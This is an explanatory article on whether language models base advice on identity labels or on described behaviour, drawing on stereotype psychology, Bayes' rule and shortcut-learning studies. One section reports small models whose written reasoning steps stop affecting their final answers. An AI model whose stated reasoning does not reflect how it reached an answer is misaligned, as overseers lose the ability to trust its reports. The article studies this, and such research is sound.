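# Do language models use described behaviour or only labels when they give advice?

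## What is the difference between using a label and using a description?

People who ask a language model for advice on whether to take a job, how to invest their savings or what to do about a friend often give it two kinds of information about themselves. One is a label, which names a category they belong to ("I am autistic", "I have a high tolerance for risk"). The other is a description of what they do and what has happened to them. The model's advice may then suit the label, the description or some mixture of the two, and a single reply seldom shows which. The difference matters because many people do not live as a stranger would expect from their label.

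### One request in four versions

Suppose someone writes: "A colleague is having a party on Saturday. Should I go or stay home?" The writer might add a line or two of personal information in any of these ways:

- **Label:** "I am an introvert."
- **Description:** "I have looked forward to this for weeks."
- **Agreement:** "I am an extrovert. I have looked forward to this for weeks."
- **Conflict:** "I am an introvert. I have looked forward to this for weeks."

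Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, audited language models with very similar questions of the form "Should I do A or B?". In one, coworkers are going out for drinks and the writer feels drained after a long day. Some versions of the requests disclose that the writer is autistic, and others state a trait, such as having poor social skills.

A *label* is a short category word or phrase that someone applies to a person, such as a diagnosis, a group name or a declared trait. A *description* is the set of concrete facts in a prompt about what a person does, has done or faces. "I have poor social skills" is a label, even though it sounds factual, because it sums the person up without giving any such facts. "I left the last two parties within an hour" and "I feel drained after a long day" are descriptions.

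An *advice task* is a prompt in which a user asks what to do and the model recommends something. Predicting what the user will do is a different task, and a model might be good at one and poor at the other.

A *cue* is any feature of a prompt that can change the answer, whether or not it should. Labels, descriptions, spelling mistakes and the order of the two options are all cues. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that follows a cue and works on familiar cases, but fails when the cue no longer predicts the right answer. "Tell introverts to stay home" is a shortcut. A model could learn it because it would suit many introverts, but it would be bad advice for an introvert who has been looking forward to going out.

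A *spurious cue* is a feature that tends to occur with the right answer in the training data but isn't a reason for it. For example, if the sensible option happened to come second in most of the training questions, its position would be a spurious cue. The word "introvert" is harder to classify, because being an introvert is some reason to skip a party. So a model that follows a label can be taking a shortcut even when the label isn't spurious.

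A *counterfactual edit* changes one element of a prompt to see whether the answer changes. Replacing "extrovert" with "introvert" turns the agreement version into the conflict version and changes nothing else. The *label effect* is the resulting change in advice. The *description effect* is the change in advice when the description changes and the label stays fixed.

### Four decision rules

A model could answer the party question using only the label, only the description, both, or neither. If it uses neither, everyone gets the same reply. The table shows the advice each rule would produce. "Default" is the advice the model gives a writer who shares no personal information.

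| Version | Label only | Description only | Weighing of both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label (introvert) | Stay home | Default | Leans towards staying home | Default |
| Description (looking forward to it) | Default | Go | Go | Default |
| Agreement | Go | Go | Go, more firmly | Default |
| Conflict | Stay home | Go | Depends on the weights | Default |

The agreement version barely helps tell the rules apart, because a model could recommend the party based on the label, the description or both. The conflict version separates a model that uses the label from one that uses the description, but it doesn't separate a model that uses only the description from one that uses both and gives the description more weight. The label version separates those two, because the description-only model has no description to use and gives its default advice. The two models may also differ in how often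 they recommend going when someone repeats the conflict version many times.

A model's default advice can also hide whether it uses descriptions. A model that tells everybody to go to parties would give the same four answers as a model that uses every description but has the same default. Only a description that points the other way, such as "The last party left me in bed for two days", would show the difference. A good test therefore includes some descriptions that favour going and some that favour staying home.

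### When a label should count

Using only the description is not always better than using only the label, because a label can be evidence too. If the word "introvert" is the only personal information in a prompt, and introverts do more often prefer a quiet evening, then a model that ignores the word loses useful information. The writer presumably also mentioned it for a reason. Wohn and colleagues recount earlier research in which some autistic users felt they had to disclose their autism to get relevant advice, while others feared that disclosure would bring stigma into the replies.

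How much the label should count depends on what else the prompt contains. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this precise. In an invented example, 60% of users who call themselves introverts would rather stay home, compared with 40% of other users. If the prompt contains no other relevant information, the label makes a difference of 20 percentage points to the probability that the user would rather stay home.

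Suppose the user also writes "I have looked forward to this for weeks". Suppose too that 10% of people who would rather stay home write this sentence, perhaps out of politeness or mixed feelings, and 60% of people who would rather go write it. Of 100 introverts, 60 would rather stay home, and 6 of them write the sentence. The other 40 would rather go, and 24 of them write it. So 6 of the 30 introverts who write the sentence, or 20%, would rather stay home. Among 100 other users, 4 who would rather stay home and 36 who would rather go write it, so the share who would rather stay home is 4 out of 40, or 10%.

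The sentence has cut both estimates sharply and narrowed the gap between them from 20 points to 10. A second sentence that provided equally strong, independent evidence would lower the estimates to 4% and a little under 2%.

In odds, introverts start at 3 to 2 in favour of staying home and other users at 2 to 3. The sentence divides both odds by six, giving 1 to 4 and 1 to 9. The introverts' odds are 2.25 times those of the others both before and after. The label is therefore equally strong evidence in both cases, but it changes the estimate less after the description, which has brought both estimates closer to zero.

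A description can also widen the gap between groups. If the estimated chance of staying home is 20% for one group and 10% for another, a sentence that multiplies the odds by six raises the estimates to 60% and 40%. The gap doubles without any error in reasoning. A label effect that grows when a description is added is therefore not enough by itself to show that a model is stereotyping.

Advice is also coarser than an estimate. Suppose a model recommends whatever the writer more probably prefers. With the label alone, it should tell the introvert to stay home and the other user to go, because 60% and 40% lie on either side of one half. Once the sentence is in the prompt, it should tell both of them to go. On these figures, a model that still sends the introvert home in the conflict version has given the label far too much weight. (All of this assumes that good advice is advice that fits what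 the writer would prefer. Someone who would rather stay home might be better off going, and a calculation about preferences cannot settle that.)

### Screening off

Sometimes a description leaves the label with nothing to add. *Screening off* is the case in which a description carries all the information that a label could supply, so that the label should no longer matter. In symbols:

P(stay home | label, description) = P(stay home | description)

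Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt (2018) give an example in *Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy*. Someone believes that men are on average six feet tall, and that most are within two inches of that. This person then learns that a particular man is five feet five. The average is now irrelevant, and the right estimate of his height is five feet five.

A measured height settles the question, but a description can screen off a label even when it leaves the question open. In the party example, suppose introverts stay home more often only because crowds tire more of them. Crowds tire two thirds of introverts and one third of other users. Of the people whom crowds tire, 80% would rather stay home, compared with 20% of everyone else, and being an introvert makes no further difference. These figures give the same 60% for introverts and 40% for other users as before. If the writer adds, "Crowds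 don't tire me," the estimate drops to 20% whether or not the writer is an introvert. The writer's preference is still uncertain, but the label no longer helps to predict it.

"I have looked forward to this for weeks" did not have that effect, although it changed the estimates a lot. It is a sign of what the writer wants, whereas the remark about crowds states the fact that made the label informative. Whether a description screens off a label therefore depends on why the label and the preference go together, which the designer of an experiment may not know. Complete screening off is probably uncommon in everyday requests. Jussim and colleagues point out that even good intelligence tests and personality inventories predict behaviour imperfectly, and that when personal facts are incomplete, Bayes' rule requires combining them with the base rate, meaning the frequency in the group.

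### What people do with the same information

People can also use a label or a description when they judge a stranger, and psychologists have spent decades studying how they do this. In most of the experiments, participants give an impression or a prediction rather than advice, so the results are useful only as a comparison. Psychologists call the label *category information* and the description *individuating information*. Jussim and colleagues use *stereotype* to mean any belief about a group and its members, true or false.

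*Testing Impression Formation from a Bayesian Perspective* (Solanki, 2024) describes an influential experiment published by Locksley and colleagues in 1980. Participants judged how assertive a person was. Those who knew only the person's sex rated men as more assertive than women. Others also read about something the person had done, such as complaining to a store manager or buying a book. When this behaviour was diagnostic, meaning that it was relevant to assertiveness, the difference disappeared. Locksley and colleagues concluded that even a little diagnostic information is enough to eliminate the effect of a stereotype.

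In 1985, Rasinski and colleagues revisited the experiment. This time they measured participants' prior beliefs about men, women and the behaviour in question, and used Bayes' rule to calculate how much those beliefs should change. Participants again rated men and women equally, but they had still taken sex into account. They moved away from their stereotypes by less than Bayes' rule required, and they treated the assertive behaviour as more diagnostic for a woman than for a man.

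The reason is that a label can enter the calculation at two points. It can shift the starting estimate, and it can change how much the description counts. Solanki's general formula has the group in every term:

P(trait | behaviour, group) = P(trait | group) × P(behaviour | trait, group) ÷ P(behaviour | group)

The party example assumed, for simplicity, that introverts and other users write the sentence at the same rates. Suppose instead that the sentence is 2.25 times as strong a sign of wanting to go when an introvert writes it. This is plausible, since an introvert's excitement about a party is more surprising. The two estimates would then be equal, and an experimenter would record a label effect of zero even though the label had two opposite effects on the estimate.

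Psychologists also disagree about how people combine the two kinds of information. Fiske and Neuberg's *A Continuum of Impression Formation, from Category-Based to Individuating Processes* (1990) places impressions on a scale according to how much the observer uses a person's particular attributes. The category takes priority in this model. As Freeman (2024) summarises it, one dominant category emerges from the available cues and then influences impressions, memory and behaviour, unless something like attention or motivation weakens its influence.

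Kunda and Thagard argued in 1996 that the category has no such head start. They set out the theory again in *Making Sense of People* (Thagard and Kunda, 1997) as a network of linked concepts in which category, traits and behaviour all affect one another at once. In their example, seeing that someone "pushed someone" activates two readings, a violent push and a jovial shove. If the observer also sees that the person pushing is Black, the racial stereotype activates "aggressive", which strengthens the violent reading and suppresses the jovial one. This extra activation is missing if the person is White. The example comes from a 1980 study by Sagar and Schofield, in which people interpreted the same act differently depending on the race of the person doing it. Here the label mainly changes what the description means, rather than competing with it.

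In another result from the same chapter, a description removed a label's influence on one question but not on another. Participants learned that a construction worker, or an accountant, had failed to react to an insult. They rated the two as equally unaggressive, but still thought the construction worker was more likely to punch and curse. Thagard and Kunda attribute this difference to social class, a part of the stereotype that the behaviour had not changed. Evidence that a label does not affect a model's advice in one task may therefore not carry over to another.

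In a 1996 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled earlier studies, Kunda and Thagard found that individuating information had a "massive" effect and carried more weight overall than group membership. Bettencourt and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining Extremity in Evaluation of Group Members*, pooled 1,153 effect sizes from 201 studies to examine when group membership leads people to judge two individuals differently despite identical individuating information. They found considerable but qualified support for three theories of when this happens, and the direction of the effect can depend on the description. In a 1980 experiment by Linville and Jones, White participants judged a strong Black applicant to law school more favourably than an identical White one, and a weak Black applicant less favourably. Averaging over strong and weak applicants could therefore hide the effect of race.

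Bayes' rule also implies that the label should matter more when the description is vaguer, but findings on this conflict. *Perceived controllability of group membership does not moderate individuating information effects* (Rubinstein, Jussim and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which the category mattered less as the information about the individual became more diagnostic. That work concerned implicit judgments, which researchers infer from indirect measures such as reaction times. On such measures, the category sometimes keeps its influence despite contrary information about the person, whereas it is well established that such information strongly affects people's stated judgments. *In search of gender bias in evaluations and trait inferences* found that people did not rely more on gender when the information was less diagnostic. Gender only weakly influenced their evaluations, although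 they still used gender stereotypes.

Solanki compared students' judgments directly with Bayes' rule. The students estimated how likely each of a series of people was to have a certain trait. They also estimated the separate ingredients of the rule, which Solanki used to calculate what each answer should have been. The correlation between the students' answers and the calculated ones was 0.24 when the students knew only a person's category, and 0.63 when they also knew a behaviour. This is weak support for the idea that people follow Bayes' rule well when they judge individuals, because a correlation shows only that two sets of numbers rise and fall together, and the students' answers were often far from the calculated ones.

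Whether people *should* use a stereotype to judge an individual is even more contentious. In a brief to the US Supreme Court for Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins, a sex-discrimination case decided in 1989, the American Psychological Association argued that stereotypes are often overgeneralisations, and are either inaccurate or inapplicable to the person in question. Jussim and colleagues reply that an accurate stereotype, like any base rate, should improve a judgment whenever personal information is incomplete. Most of the few relevant studies support their view, though Jussim and colleagues consider the research too limited for strong conclusions.

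Jussim and colleagues' argument depends on the stereotype being accurate, and accuracy varies. They report in their review that beliefs about race and sex groups in the United States and Canada match measured differences fairly closely, but that beliefs about national character bear almost no relation to how people in those nations describe their own personalities. Similarly, a model's reliance on the word "introvert" is only as sound as the 60% figure behind it. Jussim and colleagues also accept that accuracy is not the only consideration, and that losing some of it may be justified in order to judge people on their individual characteristics alone.

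## Why would a language model follow a surface cue?

A language model learns how to use the word "introvert" in training. Developers train a model by giving it examples and adjusting its internal weights to lower the *loss*, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. The loss depends only on the outputs, so a model that reaches the right answer by following a surface cue gets the same loss as one that reaches that answer for a good reason.

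### How training rewards a cue

In a hypothetical training set of 100 questions, each with two possible answers, a real reason points to the right answer in all 100, and a spurious cue points to it in 90.

Before training, the model gives each answer a probability of 50%. The usual loss on a question is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so the average loss starts at 0.69. If the model then learns only the cue, it does best by putting 90% on the answer that the cue points to, which lowers the average loss to 0.33, less than half its starting value.

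Learning the cue also weakens the pressure to learn the reason. In a simple model of this kind, each question pushes on the weights in proportion to the probability the model still assigns to the wrong answer. At the start this is 0.5 for every question, so the total push towards the reason is 50. Once the model follows the cue, the 90 ordinary questions contribute 0.1 each and the 10 exceptions contribute 0.9 each, for a total of 18. If the cue agreed with the right answer in all 100 questions, the push would shrink towards zero, and nothing in the training data would favour the reason over the cue.

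At the start, the push towards the cue is only 40, because the 10 exceptions count against it. The model learns the cue first only if the cue is easier to learn, which it often is, because spotting a word takes less computation than working out what a situation implies. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), a study of image classifiers, describes earlier research in which neural networks tended to learn easier features whenever those were enough to classify correctly. With enough further training, the model might still learn the reason from the 10 exceptions. But training may stop before then, or the model may find a second cue that fits the exceptions.

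### Early evidence, 2018 to 2020

The best-known early evidence comes from *natural language inference*, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Researchers built two large datasets for the task, SNLI and MultiNLI, by giving crowd workers a premise and asking them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

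In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier to judge whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, but showed it only the hypothesis. Without the other sentence, the classifier should have done no better than guessing. It chose correctly for 67% of SNLI examples, compared with 34% for always picking the most common answer, and for 52 to 54% of MultiNLI examples, compared with about 35%.

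The classifier succeeded because the crowd workers had habits. To contradict a premise, they often wrote "nobody" or "never", or said that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. To write an entailed sentence, they replaced "dog" with "animal". The instructions for SNLI included the example "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment. The cue is hard to remove because it lies in how the examples are distributed, not in errors in individual examples. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would turn "no" into a cue for the other two answers.

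They then tested three of the best inference models of the time, which were given both sentences. On SNLI, these models were right on 92 to 93% of the examples that the simple classifier had got right, and on 69 to 73% of the others. This gap suggests that the models used the same cues, though hypotheses without telltale words may also be harder for other reasons.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test called HANS, in which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer half the time. The shortcut is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. "The actor was paid by the judge" contains every word of "The actor paid the judge", but doesn't entail it. HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, some of which test narrower versions of the shortcut.

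McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, then a leading language model. All four almost always answered "entailment", so they scored nearly 100% on the half of the test where that was right and mostly below 10% on the half where it was wrong. Guessing would have scored 50% on either half. Crowd workers who answered some of the same questions scored 75% and 77% on the two halves, so the second half was not simply harder.

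The training data resembled the invented example above. MultiNLI contained 2,158 cases that supported the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it, so the rule held in 89% of these cases. In 133 of the exceptions, about half, the premise contained a negation and the hypothesis did not. A model could learn a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever it saw that pattern, and keep the word-overlap rule for everything else.

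BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge to do better. Other researchers had found that it did well on tasks that require telling a subject from an object, yet it scored 0% on the HANS items that swap the two. McCoy and colleagues concluded that training on MultiNLI had not taught BERT how that knowledge applies to inference. Similarly, a model might be able to explain what a description implies but fail to use that when it gives advice.

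McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, increasing it by about 8%, and most of the models then did very well on the test. This fix requires knowing the shortcut well enough to write counterexamples. The improvement also carried over only partly to sentence types missing from the added examples. BERT scored 0% on one of these types, in which a passive premise entails the hypothesis. The added examples included many passive premises that did not entail the hypothesis, so BERT may have learned a new shortcut about passives.

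*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of failures like these. In its simplest demonstration, a small network learned to tell stars from moons using pictures in which stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes changed places, because it had learned their location instead of their shape.

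Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by how far each one keeps working. Some rules fit only the training examples. Others, called shortcuts, also work on new examples from the same source but fail when the source changes. A few still work after the source changes. An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data, so it cannot reveal a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

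More data does not necessarily help. If most cows in photographs stand on grass, most cows in a larger collection of photographs will too.

### What later work adds

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that a model that sees only the hypothesis still associates "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" with contradiction. Datasets written by language models instead of crowd workers also contain such cues. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers that saw only the hypothesis did well on these datasets too. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which may mean that the models produce similar cues.

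However, models do not always use the cues in their data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns in MultiNLI, each written as a line of code that is true or false of any example, and kept ten that each reliably occurred with one answer. They then made counterfactual edits that removed a pattern but preserved the relation between the two sentences, and measured how far a classifier's probability for the associated answer fell. BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pre-training, depended on six. Neither model depended on the pattern that combined a word like "always" in the premise with one like "never" in the hypothesis, although it multiplied the odds of a particular answer by ten.

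Ravuru and Srivastava also studied CivilComments, a set of online comments that classifiers sort into toxic and non-toxic. Six of the ten patterns they found there were words that name a demographic group, and both models depended on the patterns. After ordinary training, RoBERTa did much better than BERT on HANS, at 74% against 52%. But on the combination of group and answer where each model did worst in CivilComments, RoBERTa scored 56% and BERT 59%. Stronger pre-training seems to have weakened the word-overlap shortcut without weakening the one that links group names to toxicity. (Both models date from 2018 and 2019 and are tiny by current standards, so the scores themselves say little about today's assistants.)

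Ravuru and Srivastava used the same patterns to balance the data for retraining. In the best cases, this raised BERT's score on HANS to 65% and its worst-group score on CivilComments to 72%. Researchers don't have to name the shortcut in advance, but the method can find only cues that a simple true-or-false test on the text can detect.

### Searching the web because of a tag

These models only sort text into categories. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent, a language model that can act by calling tools. Their agent, Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could search the web or run Python code. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question and training strengthens whatever it did before a correct answer.

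Yang and colleagues trained an agent on 1,000 questions. Half asked for facts, which usually calls for a search, and half were maths problems, which usually call for code. In each training run, they added one cue to all the factual questions: a tag that looked like a web-index entry, a tag with the word "reference", or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of these cues indicates whether a question needs a search. After training, they added the same cue to maths problems from two collections, DeepMath and GSM8K, and measured how often the agent searched.

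| Cue used in training | DeepMath, without cue | DeepMath, with cue | GSM8K, without cue | GSM8K, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| Answer-tag instruction | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Reference tag | 1.8% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 21.3% |

After the same training without cues, the agent never searched on more than 4% of these problems. On GSM8K, the web-index tag raised the search rate by 39 percentage points, but accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so someone who checked only the agent's answers could easily have missed the shortcut.

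The reverse experiment had a different result. Yang and colleagues added code-related cues, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, to the maths problems in training, and later added the same cues to factual questions. On the main set of factual questions, two of the three cues changed the use of Python by less than one percentage point. The third raised it by 5.2 points, but also raised it by 4.1 points in an agent trained without cues.

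Yang and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry arises because the agent links a cue to a tool only if it learns to use that tool successfully. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on maths. To check their explanation, they swapped the cues. Search-related cues produced no shortcut on the maths problems, where the agent had made little progress. Code-related cues on the factual questions raised unneeded searches by at most 3.5 points, so a cue seems to have a large effect only if its meaning also suits the tool. The explanation is plausible but far from established, because the study used one model and one run per condition, and the agent improved on only one task.

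The effect also depended on a strong link between the cue and the tool in training. When all the training questions with the answer-tag instruction were factual, the instruction raised searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points. When 80% were factual, the increase was 11.7 points, and at 70% or less it was at most 2.1 points.

Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut by changing the reward. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost half a point for each unnecessary one. Searches on the maths problems then fell to 0.3% or less, with or without a cue, and overall accuracy did not fall. This method can be used without knowing the cue, as long as the judge can tell when a tool is needed.

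### When a model skips its own reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a user might hope that this makes the model work through a description. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) examined when the final answer depends on the written steps in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* They trained very small language models from scratch on arithmetic such as *a* × *b* − *c*. The model first writes *d* − *c*, where *d* is the product of *a* and *b*, and then the result. All numbers are remainders after division by 97, which keeps them small.

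Wang and colleagues put errors into the training examples. In one experiment, *d* was a random number in 10% of them, while *a* or *b* was random in only 1%. The final result was always correct for the original problem. A model can therefore predict the result about 90% of the time by calculating from its written step, or about 99% of the time by ignoring that step and calculating from the problem.

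The models first learned to use the written step, which takes only one operation. With more training, they were for a time very uncertain whenever the step and the problem disagreed. Finally, they still wrote the step down but it no longer affected the result, and accuracy rose from 90% to 99%. The models kept using the written steps when these contained few enough errors. They kept using them despite more errors when the problem was more complicated, because skipping the step was then harder to learn. The sound method was thus the easier one to learn here, unlike in HANS.

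In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues tested shortcuts directly, using problems of the form (*a* ± *b*) × *c*, with results given as remainders after division by 38. If *c* is 0, the result is always 0, and if *c* is 19, the result is 0 half the time. They treated these values of *c*, along with 2, as a shortcut feature. On problems with this feature, the models more often got the right result after writing a wrong step, and randomly replacing the number in the step changed their predictions less. Wang and colleagues conclude that shortcuts make models more likely to skip reasoning.

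However, the arithmetic alone could produce much of this pattern. The written step is *d* × *c*, so when *c* is 0, a model that actually multiplied would get the right result whatever value of *d* it used. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about shortcuts. The results on errors in training do not have this problem, but they come from models far smaller and simpler than any that gives advice.

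### Removing a known cue at the time of the question

Most remedies require retraining the model, which an ordinary user cannot do. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that changes the prompt instead. It makes one copy of the prompt for each possible value of the cue, runs the model on each copy and averages the predictions. For the party question, this could mean asking once as an introvert and once as an extrovert, with the same description both times.

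The method rests on an assumption about how the cue and the rest of the text are related. If they are independent of each other once the right answer is known, then

log-odds of the model's prediction = log-odds from the rest of the text + a constant for the cue

The party example had the same structure, because being an introvert multiplied the odds by 2.25 with or without the description. Averaging over all values of the cue treats every prompt alike, so the model ranks prompts exactly as it would using only the rest of the text, though the probabilities can still be too high or too low.

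Matton and colleagues tested six open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families. In one task, a model judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the prompt ended with the user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is incorrect". The score was the chance that the model rated a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.5. The test set was arranged so that the opinion was usually misleading. Without extra training, the models averaged 0.11 because they followed the opinion. Averaging over the possible opinions raised the score to 0.61.

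The second task was to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the cue. The same models improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Gains were much larger for models that Matton and colleagues had first fine-tuned on data in which gender and occupation were closely linked. For example, in models fine-tuned on the full text, a version of the method that chooses how to weight the copies raised the score from 0.27 to 0.93. All these figures come from test sets that reverse the link between cue and answer. This is a worst case, so gains in ordinary use would probably be smaller.

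To use the method, the user has to know the cue and its possible values, and be able to edit the cue without changing anything else. A stated opinion is easy to replace, but for the biographies, Matton and colleagues used Claude Opus to rewrite names and pronouns. A more basic limit for advice is that the method removes a label's influence entirely. That is right if the label adds no information beyond the description, but it loses information if the label is still evidence about what the person wants.

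### Finding shortcut examples during training

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, try to prevent a model from learning the shortcut. Their method, SART, computes the gradient of each training example, which is the direction in which that example would move the model's weights, and compares it with the gradient from a validation set on which the shortcut does not work. It treats an example as suspicious if the two directions disagree, or if most of the example's gradient comes from the final answer rather than the reasoning before it. SART gives suspicious examples less weight in training and removes parts of their gradients.

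Cao and colleagues tested SART on a model with 3.2 million parameters and three artificial tasks. In the simplest, the model decides whether *a* + *b* is at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether *a* is at least 5. The shortcut rule determined the answer in 70% of the training examples and the true rule in the other 30%. On test cases where the two rules disagree, accuracy across the tasks averaged 19.4% with ordinary training and 87.9% with SART. The best competing method on these cases, which drops examples the model already answers with high confidence, reached 54.6%.

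The improvement is large, but a table of results for different settings lists only 74.2% for what appear to be the same settings. Each half of SART reached only about 40% alone, and Cao and colleagues do not fully explain why the combination does so much better. The method can be used without naming the shortcut, but it needs a validation set that follows only the true rule. Whoever builds that set must already know the right answers for cases where the shortcut fails.

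### Why advice may be especially exposed

None of these experiments asked a model for advice, so applying their results to advice is an inference. The maths task that included the user's opinion comes closest, but a maths solution, unlike much advice, is either correct or not.

A label has several of the properties that made models more likely to follow cues in these studies. It is a single word or short phrase, and plenty of text connects categories such as introverts, autistic people or cautious investors with typical advice. The label's meaning also suits that advice, much as the web-index tag suited searching. A description is harder to learn from, because people can word the same fact in many ways and its implications depend on the rest of the request. Introverts who can't wait for a party may also be rare in the training text, as exceptions to the word-overlap rule were in MultiNLI.

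Advice also seldom has a right answer that anyone can check. Training can correct a wrong answer to a maths problem, but usually nobody finds out whether the introvert should have gone to the party. Developers can instead train a model on people's preferences between replies, but a rater who reads "I am an introvert" may well prefer the reply that recommends a quiet evening, because it looks personal. Ravuru and Srivastava found that surface cues (length, formatting and apologetic refusals) were associated with which reply was preferred in parts of RewardBench2, a collection of such comparisons, though they did not test whether any model had learned to use them. A judge like the one Yang and colleagues used for tool calls would be of limited help, because judging advice would require knowing how much the label should count.

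There are also reasons to doubt that a model would follow a surface cue. People describe their circumstances at length when they ask for advice, so models have seen many descriptions together with replies that take them into account. The link between a label and the best advice may also be too weak to produce a shortcut. In the party example, only 60% of introverts would rather stay home, and Yang and colleagues found almost no effect when the link was 70% or weaker. But a model learns from what people write, and people could advise introverts to stay home much more than 60% of the time.

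## How can a test separate the two?

An experimenter can find out which information affects the advice by making a counterfactual edit to each of many prompts and comparing the replies before and after. The result may be a *flip rate*, the share of prompts on which the edit changes the model's answer. If the experimenter runs each version many times, the result may also be the difference in how often the model gives a particular answer before and after the edit. Rewording alone can change an answer, so a careful experimenter also measures a *paraphrase baseline*, which is how much answers change when the prompt is reworded but its meaning stays the same.

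The table lists four edits, roughly from weakest to strongest, and shows which of the four decision rules from the party example are consistent with each result.

| Edit | Rules left if the advice changes | Rules left if it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Add or remove a label | Label only, both | All four |
| Swap a label for its opposite | Label only, both | Description only, neither, or both with little weight on the label |
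| Reverse the definition of an invented label | Description only, both | Label only, neither |
| Reverse one fact in the description | Description only, both | Label only, neither, or both with little weight on the fact |

No single edit picks out one rule. That takes a design that varies the label and the description together.

### Adding, removing or swapping a label

Suppose someone tells a model that they have been looking forward to a party, and the model advises them to go. When they add "I am an introvert", it advises them to stay home. The description is the same both times, so the model cannot be using only the description or giving everyone the same reply. It may be following the label alone or weighing the label against the description.

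If adding a label doesn't change the advice, the test rules out nothing, because a label-only model that tells everyone to stay home by default would give the same answer with or without the word "introvert". A label is also a personal disclosure, and a model might become more cautious with anyone who discloses something, whatever the category.

Swapping "introvert" for "extrovert" avoids both problems. The sentence keeps its form, and the two labels imply opposite advice, so a model that uses only the label would change its advice even if one of the two answers matched its default.

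Tests of this kind have a precedent in software engineering, whose methods Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues adapted in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) to create CheckList, a set of tests for language models. In one type, the *invariance test*, the tester makes a change that should not matter and checks that the output stays the same. In November 2019, they used tweets about airlines to test commercial models that classify text as positive or negative. Replacing one place name with another, such as "Cuba" with "Canada", changed the classification in 7% of cases for Microsoft's model, 15% for Amazon's and 21% for Google's.

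An invariance test is useful for advice because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer, only that two answers should agree. But the tester needs a reason to expect agreement. Replacing "Canada" with "Cuba" plainly doesn't make a tweet more positive, but advice should always stay the same after a label swap only if the label adds no relevant information to the description.

### Replacing the label with an invented word

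A test can use an invented label, as in "I am a velder. Velders leave gatherings early and need a quiet day afterwards." No training text contains advice for velders, so the model can rely only on the behaviour described in the definition. The experimenter then reverses the definition, so that velders stay until the end and ask where the next party is. If the advice reverses too, the model is neither following labels alone nor ignoring personal information.

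This does not show what the model would do if a familiar label competed with the description. An experimenter can test that by giving "velder" and "introvert" the same definition and comparing the advice the model gives after "I am a velder" and "I am an introvert". Any difference beyond the paraphrase baseline comes from what the model associates with "introvert".

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, used a similar idea to test whether models' skills were general or tied to familiar conditions. For each of 11 tasks, they kept the solving procedure the same but changed an assumption in the prompt. In one task, the model worked with "ThonPy", an invented language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. In another, it added numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 27 + 62 makes 100. A model with a general procedure should do about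 equally well under both sets of conditions.

"Reasoning or Reciting?" tested versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 that were current in 2023. GPT-4 consistently did worse when the usual rules of a task were changed. It got 100% of two-digit additions right in base 10 but only 23% in base 9. When told to think step by step, it got 98% and 39% right. With the same instruction, it correctly worked out what a program would do 74% of the time in Python and 25% of the time in ThonPy, an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0.

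GPT-4 might have misunderstood the new conditions, so Wu and colleagues added an easier comprehension check. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one, and GPT-4 was right 90% of the time. It had mostly understood the changed rule but often failed to apply it in a sum. It also did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill, since they usually beat chance, but also relied on procedures that fit only the usual conditions. Sixteen worked examples raised GPT-4's score in base 9 to 88%, which closed most of the gap.

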